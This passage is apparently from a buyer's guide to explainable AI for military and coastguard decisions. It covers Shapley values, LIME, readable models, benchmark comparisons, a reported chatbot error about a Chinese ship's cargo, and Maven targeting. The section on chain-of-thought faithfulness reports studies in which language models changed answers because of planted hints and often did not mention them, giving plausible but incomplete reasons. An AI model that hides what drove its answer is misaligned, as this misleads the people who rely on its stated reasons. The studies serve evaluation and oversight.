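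A commander could easily misuse the Shapley column. After hearing that A's aerial is broken, the commander might subtract 1.6 from the score and get −1.1, a probability of 0.25. The counterfactual showed that the true probability without that sign is 0.18.

The attributions also depend on the comparison group. If the supplier compared A only with old tankers, 60% of which go silent, the transponder's attribution would fall from 1.6 to 0.8 and the port call would have the largest attribution, even though A had not changed. A specification that requires Shapley values should therefore name the comparison group.

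Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only attributions that meet three conditions. The attributions must add up to the model's output, a missing input must get zero, and an input's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. Suppliers may cite this proof as a reason to trust the method, but it doesn't show that the explanation is useful for a particular decision. A commander deciding whether to board a vessel, for example, may not need to know how much each input contributed to the output.

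The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of signs. Four signs have 16 possible sets, but 30 have more than a billion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute, meaning that no known method is fast for every large case. The usual shortcuts assume that the inputs are independent or the model is linear. Real ship data would violate the first assumption, because smugglers who switch off their transponders often also call at listed ports. Software that treats inputs as independent also runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as a rowing boat with a tanker's draught, and includes the meaningless outputs in the average.

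### When two signs matter only together

Suppose a network adds 2 points when a silent transponder and a port call occur together, and nothing for either one alone. Compare a ship that shows both signs with one that shows neither. If the calculation includes the silence first, the silence adds 0 and the port call adds 2. In the other order, the port call adds 0 and the silence adds 2. The Shapley method averages the two orders and credits each sign with 1, though neither does anything alone. (With the frequencies above and the average ship as the comparison, the attributions are 0.88 and 1.08.)

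A model that added 1 point for each sign separately would produce the same two bars. The two models would give different scores to a ship that is silent but has not called at a listed port, and the chart can't show which model the coastguard has bought. A commander who knows that a ship is silent because of a broken aerial would expect discounting that sign to lower the score by 1 point, but it would lower it by 2.

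LIME does not solve the problem, because its result depends on how the variants of the ship are weighted, a setting that few users will know exists. If every variant counts equally, LIME's surrogate also gives each sign a value of 1. If the variant with neither sign counts for almost nothing, the surrogate gives each sign a value of nearly 2, so the bars add up to almost 4 although the effect is 2.

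A readable model can include the combination as the rule "silent transponder and listed port, +2". For a network, the counterfactual test from the previous section is safer than a bar chart because it would show the full loss of 2 points.

### Heat maps and similar past cases

The usual post-hoc explanation for photographs is a saliency map. The software calculates how strongly each part of the image affects the score for a label and colours the image accordingly. AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself* reports an example from David Gunning, who managed DARPA's programme. A system trained to tell wolves from huskies depended on the snow in the background, because snow appeared in all the wolf photographs and none of the husky ones. Highlighting the relevant parts of the image exposed the fault in a way that an analyst would need no mathematics to see.

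A saliency map shows which pixels were important but not how the model used them. In Rudin's example, the maps explaining why a photograph of a dog might be a "Siberian husky" or a "transverse flute" look essentially the same. In a photograph of ship C, a bright patch on the waterline would be equally consistent with "papers match" and "papers do not match". Buyers should also ask to see the map for the runner-up label, since Rudin complains that demonstrations often show only the map for the correct label.

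Another approach is to search the training records for the cases that the network represents most like the current one, and show them with their outcomes. DAIS's *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a summary of research involving British and American defence laboratories, reports that users preferred such examples for images, audio and sensor data, and preferred LIME for text. This preference doesn't show that examples improve decisions. Examples also work poorly for rejections, because the coastguard has few outcomes for ships like B.

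Past cases can also be a built-in explanation if the model predicts from them. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model that averages the outcomes of past cases, weighted by similarity. It was right 82.87% of the time across 55 datasets, against 83.05% for the comparable black-box model. Users can see the cases that produced the answer, although a neural network still determines which cases count as similar.

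### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for readable models, and that explaining a black box afterwards is a poor substitute. If a post-hoc explanation matched the model everywhere, people could discard the model and use the explanation. Because it doesn't, it is wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. This argument is strongest against explanations meant to cover the whole model. LIME is meant to match the model only near one case, so errors elsewhere don't count against it. But the interaction example shows that it can also mislead the user about that case.

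Even an explanation that predicts the model's outputs well may give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and criticised COMPAS for depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend only on factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. A surrogate model of a ship-scoring network could similarly attribute ship A's suspicious score to its being an old tanker, when the network uses only the silent transponder and old tankers often go silent. A commander who then checked the ship's age would learn nothing useful.

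Rudin also argues that users can't easily add outside knowledge, such as the fact that an aerial is broken, to a score when they can't see how it was calculated, and that complicated inputs lead to mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with 4% for a scorecard with four signs.

Rudin's most disputed claim is that readable models need not be less accurate. She calls the supposed trade-off a myth and criticises the chart in DARPA's original call for proposals, which shows accuracy falling as explainability rises but has no units and is not based on data. A list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, had error rates similar to COMPAS's on records from one Florida county. In her work predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at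 most 1% on a fixed dataset, and her team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

She offers a reason to expect this elsewhere. If many different models fit the data about equally well, one of them is probably simple. She presents this as a theory, and a buyer can test whether it holds for a particular dataset.

Post-hoc methods are still useful in testing. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. A misleading explanation is also likely to do less harm in testing, where it may waste an afternoon, than in operations, where it may lead a commander to board the wrong ship.

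### Where simple models have trouble

Rudin's case is weakest for photographs, sonar and radio signals, which have no short list of meaningful inputs. A scorecard of pixels would be useless because a single pixel means nothing. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition, and proposes building the explanation into the network. A 2019 design by Chen, Li, Rudin and others compares parts of a bird, such as the head and throat, with typical parts from its training photographs, and calculates its answer by adding up the similarities. But the network also learns its own measure of similarity, which people cannot interpret. In a version for ships, a patch of hull might match because of its rust rather than its shape, and the user could not tell.

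A different kind of objection is that simple rules need to be kept secret, since an opponent who learns one can stay just below its threshold. Rudin replies that a well-designed rule is hard to game, because improving the score should mean improving the thing it measures. This works for some of the coastguard's signs. A smuggler who improves the score by leaving the transponder on also becomes easier to track. It does not work for others, since a smuggler can improve the score without altering the cargo by waiting until a change of owner no longer counts as "recent".

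A better reply is that a model can be readable to the commander and secret from everyone else. A readable model is more likely to leak than a network, because any officer could memorise "three signs out of four". Nobody can memorise a network, but a smuggler who obtained a copy could test invented ships on it until one passed. With either model, the coastguard could board a few low-scoring ships at random. A ship showing only two signs would then no longer be sure of safe passage, and the coastguard would learn how many of its decisions not to board were wrong.

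### How much accuracy a readable model costs

The recent evidence is good for tables of data. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared models on four collections of classification tasks. It limited training to 1,600 rows, which suits a coastguard that has inspected only a few thousand ships. Logistic regression is the type of formula the coastguard uses. CatBoost combines many decision trees into a model too large to read. TabICLv2 is a tabular foundation model, a network pre-trained on tables that can make predictions for a new table without further training.

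| Collection (number of datasets) | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| TALENT (181) | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The readable EBM is within two points of CatBoost on every collection and slightly ahead on one. It trails the foundation model by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Logistic regression trails the EBM by 6 to 11 points, so moving from a formula to an additive model closes much of the gap with little loss of readability.

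The results on the TabArena leaderboard, which covers 51 datasets, are less favourable to the EBM. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten comparisons for every one lost (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). In the November 2026 results in *TabAbax* (2026), a tuned EBM scores 1220, tuned CatBoost 1389 and the best foundation model 1957. At these ratings, CatBoost should beat the EBM nearly three times in four, and the best foundation model should beat the EBM about 99 times in 100.

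Elo measures how often a model wins but not by how much. TabArena's other main measure, "improvability", captures the size of the gap. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) defines it as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the model's on each dataset, averaged over all datasets. It is 21% for the EBM and 17% for CatBoost. A 21% improvement would reduce an error of 10% to about 8%, so the foundation model can win almost every comparison even if its accuracy is only a few points higher.

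When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the leaderboard, the top model led tuned CatBoost by 94 points, and by November 2026 the lead had grown to 568. Rudin's claim that algorithms barely differ on structured data still roughly holds between EBMs and tree ensembles, but no longer for the best models.

Averages also hide large differences between tasks. *XNNTab* (2025) reports F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, for seven datasets. On one, logistic regression scored 0.70 and XGBoost, another large ensemble of trees, scored 0.72. On another, they scored 0.36 and 0.97, but a decision tree scored 0.93, so the gap there was mostly due to logistic regression's straight-line formula. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs did best overall, but for classification, a dataset's characteristics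 were of little use in predicting which method would do best. Buyers therefore need to try several readable models on their own data.

Rudin would object that these benchmarks use fixed datasets, whereas much of the benefit of a readable model comes from finding and fixing faults in the data. The coastguard also has a simpler reason to doubt a supplier's accuracy claims. Four yes-or-no signs allow only 16 kinds of ship, so given enough inspections, a printed table with the violation rate for each kind would be as accurate as any network using the same signs. A network could do better only with richer inputs, such as the hours of silence or the ship's speed. The buyer should ask whether a claimed gain comes from the model or from the inputs, because an additive model can use hours of silence too.

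None of these benchmarks covers photographs or free text, where the evidence is much thinner. Rudin reports that the prototype networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, but those networks date from 2019, so the result is weak evidence about the accuracy gap today. A text model that counts words is readable but can't distinguish "the crew attacked the pirates" from "the pirates attacked the crew". Suppliers of image and text systems should therefore have to measure the accuracy gap on the buyer's material. Reasons written by a language model need separate checks, because fluent text may have little to do with how the system reached its output.

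### Making the choice

Rudin suggests that governments could require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A buyer can include the same requirement in an invitation to bid without waiting for a law. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) similarly recommends starting with linear models and small trees, then moving on to additive models, and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity.

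The type of data determines where to start. If the inputs are columns that a user would recognise, the first candidate should be a scorecard, rule list or additive model. If they are pixels, sound or free text, part of the system will almost certainly have to be a neural network, and the designers have to decide how much of the decision to leave to it.

The buyer should express the accuracy gap as outcomes and value it according to the stakes. Suppose that 62 of every 100 boardings find a violation with the readable model, and 65 with the black box. The readable model makes up the difference if its reasons help commanders replace three fruitless boardings in every 100 with ones that find a violation. A trial can test whether they do. For decisions that are easy to reverse, the extra accuracy may be worth more than the reasons.

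Post-hoc methods can be slow because they may have to run the model thousands of times. For one model that Eisenberg and colleagues tested, a prediction with a built-in explanation took 0.03 seconds, compared with 15 seconds with LIME and 54 seconds with a general-purpose version of SHAP. The software can prepare explanations for a few ships in advance, but it must start again if the commander corrects a sign, and 54 seconds is almost half of the commander's two minutes. At the same rates, a security team with 1,000 alerts would need 15 hours of computing with SHAP and about half a minute with built-in explanations. Faster approximations exist, but they need preparation for each dataset.

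Having to explain rejections is a reason to choose built-in methods, because a scorecard shows B's points as readily as A's. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that systems should offer evidence for and against each option a person is considering, instead of defending a single recommendation. A scorecard can do this with little change. Miller intends the approach for important, infrequent decisions with time to explore the options, so it may suit the coastguard's analyst better than its commander.

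Applied to some typical tasks, these considerations lead to different choices:

| Task | Data | Stakes and time | Must it explain rejections? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose ships to board from records | Table | High; minutes | Yes | Scorecard or additive model |
| Order a queue of security alerts | Table | Low for each alert; seconds | Only for alerts it hides | The most accurate model for the order, readable rules for hiding alerts |
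| Mark vehicles on satellite images | Images | Moderate; an analyst checks | Sometimes | Network, with maps for the top two labels and similar images |
| Choose ships to board partly from photographs | Mixed | High; minutes | Yes | Network that detects signs, followed by readable rules |
| Test any of these before launch | Any | Low; weeks | Yes | Every method available, including LIME and Shapley values |

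The fourth task, the coastguard's, calls for a mixed design. A network estimates each ship's draught from a photograph, and the system compares the estimate with the cargo papers and enters the result in the scorecard as "papers do not match". The commander can read how the system combined the signs and check the one that came from a network by looking at the photograph.

The readable rules will treat the network's mistakes as fact. Suppose that 10% of ships have mismatched papers, and that the network catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of honest ships. Of every 1,000 ships, it will flag 90 correctly and 45 wrongly, so one flag in three is false. If the coastguard set the weight of 1.5 using papers that officers had checked by hand, that weight is too high for the network's flags. The supplier should fit the weights to the network's output.

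An analyst can also check the flags that affect eligibility. A flag makes a ship eligible only if the ship has exactly two of the other three signs. With the frequencies assumed earlier, this applies to about six ships in every 1,000. Checking those six photographs would catch nearly all the false flags that could wrongly make a ship eligible, while checking every flag would take 135 photographs.

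Eisenberg and colleagues combine the two kinds of model differently. Their foundation model finds similar past cases and supplies target predictions, and a linear rule fitted to these makes the final prediction. The method's accuracy was within 1.6 points of TabICLv2's on all four collections. Each input's contribution to the rule is exact, but the contributions don't show how the network chose the cases, so an input with a contribution of zero may still have influenced the result. A faster variant gave users no reasons for 44% of the real cases tested because every contribution was zero, so a buyer should ask how often this happens.

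AFCEA's article also describes training a decision tree alongside a network and using the tree to explain the network. The network still makes the decision, so the tree is a post-hoc explanation and may differ from the network's decision, even though the arrangement looks like a mixed design. To tell the two apart, the buyer can ask the supplier to disconnect the network once it has reported its signs for a few hundred test ships. In a true mixed design, the rules will still produce exactly the same list.

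## Getting reasons from systems built on language models

A supplier may offer the coastguard a system that uses a language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, instead of a formula. The model reads each ship's file and writes "Board A" followed by three sensible reasons. If the commander asks why it didn't choose B, it writes an answer to that too. It can respond to every question in the coastguard's matrix in plain English within seconds, so it may look like the most explainable system on offer.

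When a user asks a language model for its reasons, the model only produces a likely continuation of the text so far, which now includes its own recommendation. These answers are not built-in explanations, because they are not a readout of the billions of weights the model calculates with. They also differ from ordinary post-hoc explanations such as LIME's. Despite its faults, LIME runs the model on variants of ship A and measures the results, so its bars depend on how the model behaves.

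The reasons a language model gives may be true, but the model learned from text in which people justify their decisions, so it can produce plausible reasons whatever caused its recommendation. Suppose it chose ship A because A's file came first in the prompt, the text the model receives. It would probably still cite A's silent transponder as the reason, because reports on suspicious ships usually mention such things. The commander would confirm that the transponder was silent and feel reassured, although the model would have chosen a different ship if the files had been in a different order.

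Many models now write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new word depends on the text before it, so this working can affect the answer, unlike a justification written afterwards. But the answer also depends directly on the prompt, so something in the prompt can change the answer without appearing in the working.

### How often the working mentions what changed the answer

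Researchers call stated reasoning "faithful" if it matches what produced the answer, which is fidelity applied to text. They can't read the true reasons from the weights, so they plant one and check whether the model mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a typical design:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers repeat the question with a hint in front, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". They pick the hinted option at random from those the model did not choose.
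3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Another language model judges whether the working mentions the hint.

In most of the cases that remain, the hint presumably caused the switch, so a complete list of reasons would include it. (A model whose answers vary from run to run will sometimes land on the hinted option by chance.)

*Lie to Me* (2026) applied a test of this kind to a range of reasoning models. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The type of hint mattered about as much as the model. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of hints about how a grader would mark the answer but only 24.2% of those that invited it to agree with someone. Across the models, pressure to be consistent was acknowledged least, at 34.2% on average. This is a concern for anyone who uses a chatbot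 for analysis, because in a long conversation the model could be sticking to earlier conclusions without saying so.

Which text the user sees also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer, and compared the working with the final answer shown to the user. Both mentioned the hint in 32.4% of cases, only the working did in 55.4%, only the final answer did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%. A commander who read only the final answers would have learned of the hint about a third of the time, and one who also read the working up to 88% of the time. The true figure for the working may be lower, because the study looked for keywords. According to *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, working can mention a hint in a final check without having used it.

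The same paper argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It may omit one influence and still describe steps the model took, just as an officer's log can be accurate about A's three signs but leave out the colleague who first pointed at A. The mention rates therefore measure how often the stated reasons are incomplete, not how often they are false. This correction is fair, but it is of limited help to the commander. If the model flagged A only after an analyst typed "A looks bad to me", the commander needs to know that, because the model's agreement then adds little to the analyst's hunch.

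These experiments used exam-style questions, so their percentages won't apply to ship files or intelligence reports. A buyer should have the supplier run the test on the buyer's own material with the exact version of the model on offer, using realistic hints such as a senior officer's suspicion or last week's assessment. The contract should also specify how the supplier calculates the rate, because the method can change the result. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scores 89.9% if every case counts equally, but 74.6% if every type of hint counts equally.

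### Asking for evidence the user can check

A buyer who can't rely on the model's explanations of its own output can ask for evidence that people can check. The most useful evidence is a link from each factual claim to the exact passage that supports it. A link to a forty-page document is not enough, because a user with only two minutes won't search it.

Suppose the model writes "A called at a listed port on 3 May" and links to a port agent's note that reads "A expected 3 May". The note has the right ship, port and date, but it doesn't support the claim, because an expected ship may never arrive. Without the port call, A's probability is 0.27 and the team stays in port. Software can easily catch invented citations by checking that the note exists and contains the quoted words, but that check would miss this error. A person would have to read the note, or a second model, which can also make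 mistakes, would have to compare it with the claim.

A longer report is more likely to contain an unsound citation. If each of 20 claims independently has a 95% chance of a sound citation, the chance that all 20 citations are sound is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

A citation can also be accurate but point to an unreliable source. The port agent may be wrong, or the note may be a year old. Two notes may both repeat a third, so one rumour looks like two confirmations. Each link should show who reported the information, when they observed it, and where they got it. Links also can't show what the model left out, such as a later note that A had turned back.

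The system should also mark which sentences report a source and which are inferences, as American standards already require of human analysts. For example, the system might write that ship A called at a port on 3 May, that the port was loading only sanctioned oil that day, and that A is carrying sanctioned oil. The first two claims could have perfect citations, but the third is an inference, and it is false if A only took on fuel. If the model applies the marks itself, they can be wrong in the same way as its reasons. It is safer for the surrounding software to mark every sentence as an inference until someone has matched it to a source passage. The marks must also be kept when the text is edited. They are easily lost when an analyst pastes the text into a standard form or has a model rewrite it, so the software should compare the two versions and flag any claim that has lost the link to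 its source.

Rerunning the model with a source removed tests whether an answer depends on that source, but a language model's answers often vary between runs, so one rerun proves little. Suppose the port call appears in 18 of 20 answers with the agent's note and in 12 of 20 without it. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 25, so the note probably matters, but the coastguard can't tell how much. Eighty runs with the note and eighty without would halve the margin. The 12 answers that included the port call without the note also need explaining. The model may have used another document, or only a learned association between old tankers and that port, and the analyst should find out which.

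Run one after another at ten seconds each, those 40 runs would take nearly seven minutes, which fits within the analyst's 20 minutes but not the commander's two. The test can also miss the influence of duplicated sources. If two notes repeat the same rumour, removing either one may change nothing, even though the claim rests entirely on the rumour, so the analyst has to remove all sources with the same origin together. The test doesn't detect misreading either. Removing the "expected" note would change the answer, which shows that the model used the note but not that it interpreted it correctly.

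A tool call is a request from the model to other software, for example to search a database or open a file. A log of these calls shows what the model looked for and what came back. An analyst could learn from it that the model searched for ship A only under its new name, or cited a document that it never opened. The surrounding software should write the log, because a model's own description of its searches may be wrong. The log doesn't show which of the retrieved text affected the answer, and it omits anything the model absorbed in training or found in the prompt. A log of 300 searches is also too long for a commander to read, so the analyst needs a way to filter it by claim.

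The coastguard can avoid much of this trouble by keeping its formula and using the language model only to propose signs, with links to passages for an analyst to check, as in the mixed design for photographs. The formula would then provide the answer to "Why A?". If the supplier also wants the model to write that answer as prose, software can check that each sign and number in the paragraph matches the formula's. The software would have more trouble catching an added sentence such as "this pattern is typical of smugglers", which no term in the formula supports. A fixed template avoids this problem but is duller to read.

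### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026).

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence (information from intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up this conclusion in the military's usual report format.

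Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and halted the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said the episode "almost started a war". The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive.

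The account rests on four anonymous sources. Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence on the manifest originated, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had not commented when The Straits Times published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Many outlets carried the story within days, but they were repeating CNN, so they add no independent evidence, just as two port notes with one origin count as one source.

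CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The distinction may not mean much, since a former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff". The ship's name, the exact date and the AI model are not public, according to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, and there is too little evidence to say that a boarding would have led to a clash. Nor has anyone disclosed what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*.

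The retellings even differ on who combined the sources. In most, the chatbot did, but in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave it both the signals intelligence and the public information. An investigator could use a log of tool calls to see what the chatbot found if it searched government databases itself, but would need the prompt if the analyst pasted the material in.

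Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked that inspectors general be given unrestricted access to investigate this case and the strike on the school in Minab. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

### Which questions would have exposed the error

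The right question depends on how the chatbot went wrong, which is not public. These are the main possibilities:

| Possible error | Question that would expose it | Earliest chance to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot invented the components | Which passage mentions them? | When the analyst read the answer |
| It misread a real entry, such as an ordinary industrial part | What are the entry's original words, and what would a specialist take them to mean? | Before the analyst wrote the report |
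| It joined facts about different ships or companies | Which sentences are inferences, and what connects the facts? | Before the analyst wrote the report |
| A source was itself false or out of date | Who reported this, when, and does an independent source agree? | Before the report circulated, and again before anyone prepared to board |

The best question to start with is "Which passage says so?" It takes the least time to ask, and in the first three cases it would at least have shown the analyst the original wording. It would not have been enough on its own, because an analyst who didn't know the technical terms might have read the entry and still agreed with the chatbot.

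The second use of AI made readers less likely to ask the questions. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the result as the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to trusting. Officials had to work out that a chatbot had produced the contents, which suggests that the report didn't make this obvious. From the familiar format, readers could assume that a person had weighed the sources. An "AI-assisted" label would have helped a little, but it could soon appear on nearly everything. More than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative-AI platform, in its first five months, according to TechRadar. It would have been more useful to mark the sentence about the cargo as a chatbot's inference that nobody had checked against the manifest.

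The officials who halted the operation asked about the underlying intelligence only after aircraft were in the air, and nothing in CNN's account suggests that a rule required them to ask. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*, several officials told CNN that there is no single set of standards for verifying information from AI tools, and one source said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community.

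A commander can insist on checking any single claim that would justify an operation by itself, even though nobody could check the output of a million users line by line. For the Chinese ship, that claim was the sentence about the cargo. Before aircraft take off or a team leaves port, someone other than the author could be required to read the original passage behind the claim and record having done so. This would delay some urgent operations by a few minutes, and an exception might be needed when an attack is already under way. A cargo ship takes days to cross an ocean, so there would be time for the check.

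### Maven and the tools that generate target options

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps US commanders find and choose targets. An opinion article in War on the Rocks states that Maven was running Anthropic's language model Claude during the war with Iran, and that it helped to generate and prioritise targets. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas cites sources familiar with US operations who said that tools such as Claude had sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders.

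CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources who confirmed the use of Claude, but the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using the model. Public accounts rarely separate what the language model does from what Maven's databases, image recognition and ranking software do. A buyer would need to know which component produced each output, because a language model's summary should link to the passages it is based on, while a coordinate from a database should come with its source and date.

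The software may also have changed since the war began. According to Fortune (2026), Claude was until recently the only AI model authorised in classified settings, but around the start of March, after a dispute over limits on its use, President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Another model may produce different reasons from the same files, so any test of explanations would need repeating.

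It is therefore unclear what reasons, if any, a commander sees beside a target that Maven suggests, or whether a language model writes them. The DoD Inspector General lists a joint evaluation from February 2026 of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, integrated Maven. The report may answer these questions, but it is classified.

Lack of time is the obvious obstacle to checking a system's reasons. The War on the Rocks article calculates that the thousand strikes widely reported for the first 24 hours of the war allowed about 86 seconds per decision. That figure assumes that one person made every decision in sequence. Ten teams working in parallel would have had more than 14 minutes for each, and staff may have approved some targets long before the war. But even 14 minutes is not much time to read sources, and the article argues that commanders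 need new forms of oversight, including AI that looks for objections to each recommendation. It also insists that the systems stay auditable. After a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed, which would have been impossible if software had nominated the target through a process nobody could trace.

The strike on the school in Minab shows why a link to a source needs a date. Air Force Times reports that sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school. The senators' letter cites public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated data. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and others familiar with the campaign,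 who instead blamed people. These accounts are compatible if people failed to update a record and software then passed it on. A link to that record would have worked, since the record existed and supported the claim. Only the date of the last observation, or a search for evidence against the target, would have raised a doubt. The Decoder reported in its headline that the military had missed a note identifying one of the targets as a school.

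Newer tools also generate options themselves. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, Tucker (2026) reported in June on one built around software agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a series of steps. He also noted continuing concerns about how to govern such agents. An agent's output at one step becomes its evidence at the next, so an early inference can look like a fact by the time an option reaches the commander. Each step must therefore pass on both the inference marks and the links.

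Rejections are harder to explain with an agent than with the coastguard's system, which scores every ship it knows about. An agent may drop an option halfway through or never consider it, and in either case the language model will readily write a reason if a commander asks for one. The buyer should require the software to record each option when the agent drops it, along with the step and the evidence the agent had at that point. If the commander asks about an option with no record, the screen should show "not considered", and the language model should not be able to write a different answer.

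## Checking that an explanation matches what the system did

The reasons on the commander's screen may come from a formula, a method such as LIME, or a language model. A tester should check their fidelity, which is how closely they match what the system computed. This should happen before any user sees them, because a commander with two minutes can't check them.

An explanation's fidelity to the system is separate from whether it sounds sensible. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) examines a network that detects malicious Android apps. According to one explanation, the network cleared an app because the app used the touchscreen, appeared in the phone's launcher menu and had permission to go online. Malicious apps often have these features too. The researchers concluded that the network had picked up a quirk of its training data,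 so the odd explanation had exposed a fault in the model that an analyst would have missed by dismissing the explanation as a bad one.

*Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) compares explanations with what experts know about each attack and reports that SHAP sometimes missed security-critical features. SHAP may have failed to identify features the detector used, or the detector may never have used them.

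Built-in explanations need checking as well. The coastguard's formula is exact, but the screen could still show last month's weights or another ship's signs. An easy test is to compare every sign and number on the screen with the log of the calculation and treat any difference as a bug.

### Removing a sign and running the system again

There is no record of the system's true reasons to compare a post-hoc explanation with, so testers change the input and see how the output changes. In a deletion test, they remove the factor that the explanation ranks highest, run the system again, and check that the score falls further than when they remove a lower-ranked factor. In the counterfactuals for ship A, removing the silent transponder cuts p from 0.62 to 0.18, removing the port call cuts it to 0.27, and removing the new owner cuts it to 0.38.

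An explanation passes if it ranks the silent transponder first and the new owner last, and fails if it reverses them. It also helps to compare the result with chance. If the tester picked one of the four signs at random, including the mismatched papers that A doesn't show, p would average 0.36, so the top-ranked sign does much better than a random choice.

A deletion test can miss a factor that the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation names A's silent transponder and port call, in the right order, but not the new owner. The two named signs give a probability of only 0.38, so they can't be the whole reason for the recommendation. To catch this, the tester keeps the named signs, removes everything else and checks whether the decision stays the same. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) uses both tests and a third,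 which copies the named factors into a case that the model had classified differently. If the coastguard enters A's three signs in the record of a ship with none, that ship should become eligible.

*PROVEX* (2025), which describes an intrusion detector, reports such results as two numbers. "Comprehensiveness" is the fall in probability after removing everything the explanation names, and it averaged 0.82. "Sufficiency" is the difference between the original probability and the probability that the named factors produce alone. It was 0.15, and lower is better. A buyer shouldn't copy 0.82 into a contract, because even a perfect explanation of A would miss that target. Removing all three of A's signs lowers the probability by only 0.60, to 0.02. It is safer to require that removing the named factors change the decision.

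Removing a factor means putting something in its place, so a deletion test can create impossible cases, like the rowing boat with a tanker's draught. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, studied this problem in network traffic, where random changes can produce records with a maximum smaller than the average. They compared ordinary LIME with a version that repairs such records. For each version, they calculated the correlation between the importance it gave a factor and the effect of replacing that factor with its average value. The correlation changed sign between versions in five of 12 comparisons, so the way LIME generated its variants could determine whether its explanations appeared to be right or backwards. The new version also sampled differently, so the repairs may not account for the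 whole change.

Another approach is to retrain the model without the factor. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider this one of the more defensible tests, but it requires a full training run each time. It also tests a new model instead of the original. If ships that go silent tend to call at listed ports, a model retrained without silence could compensate by relying more on ports, even though the original relied on silence.

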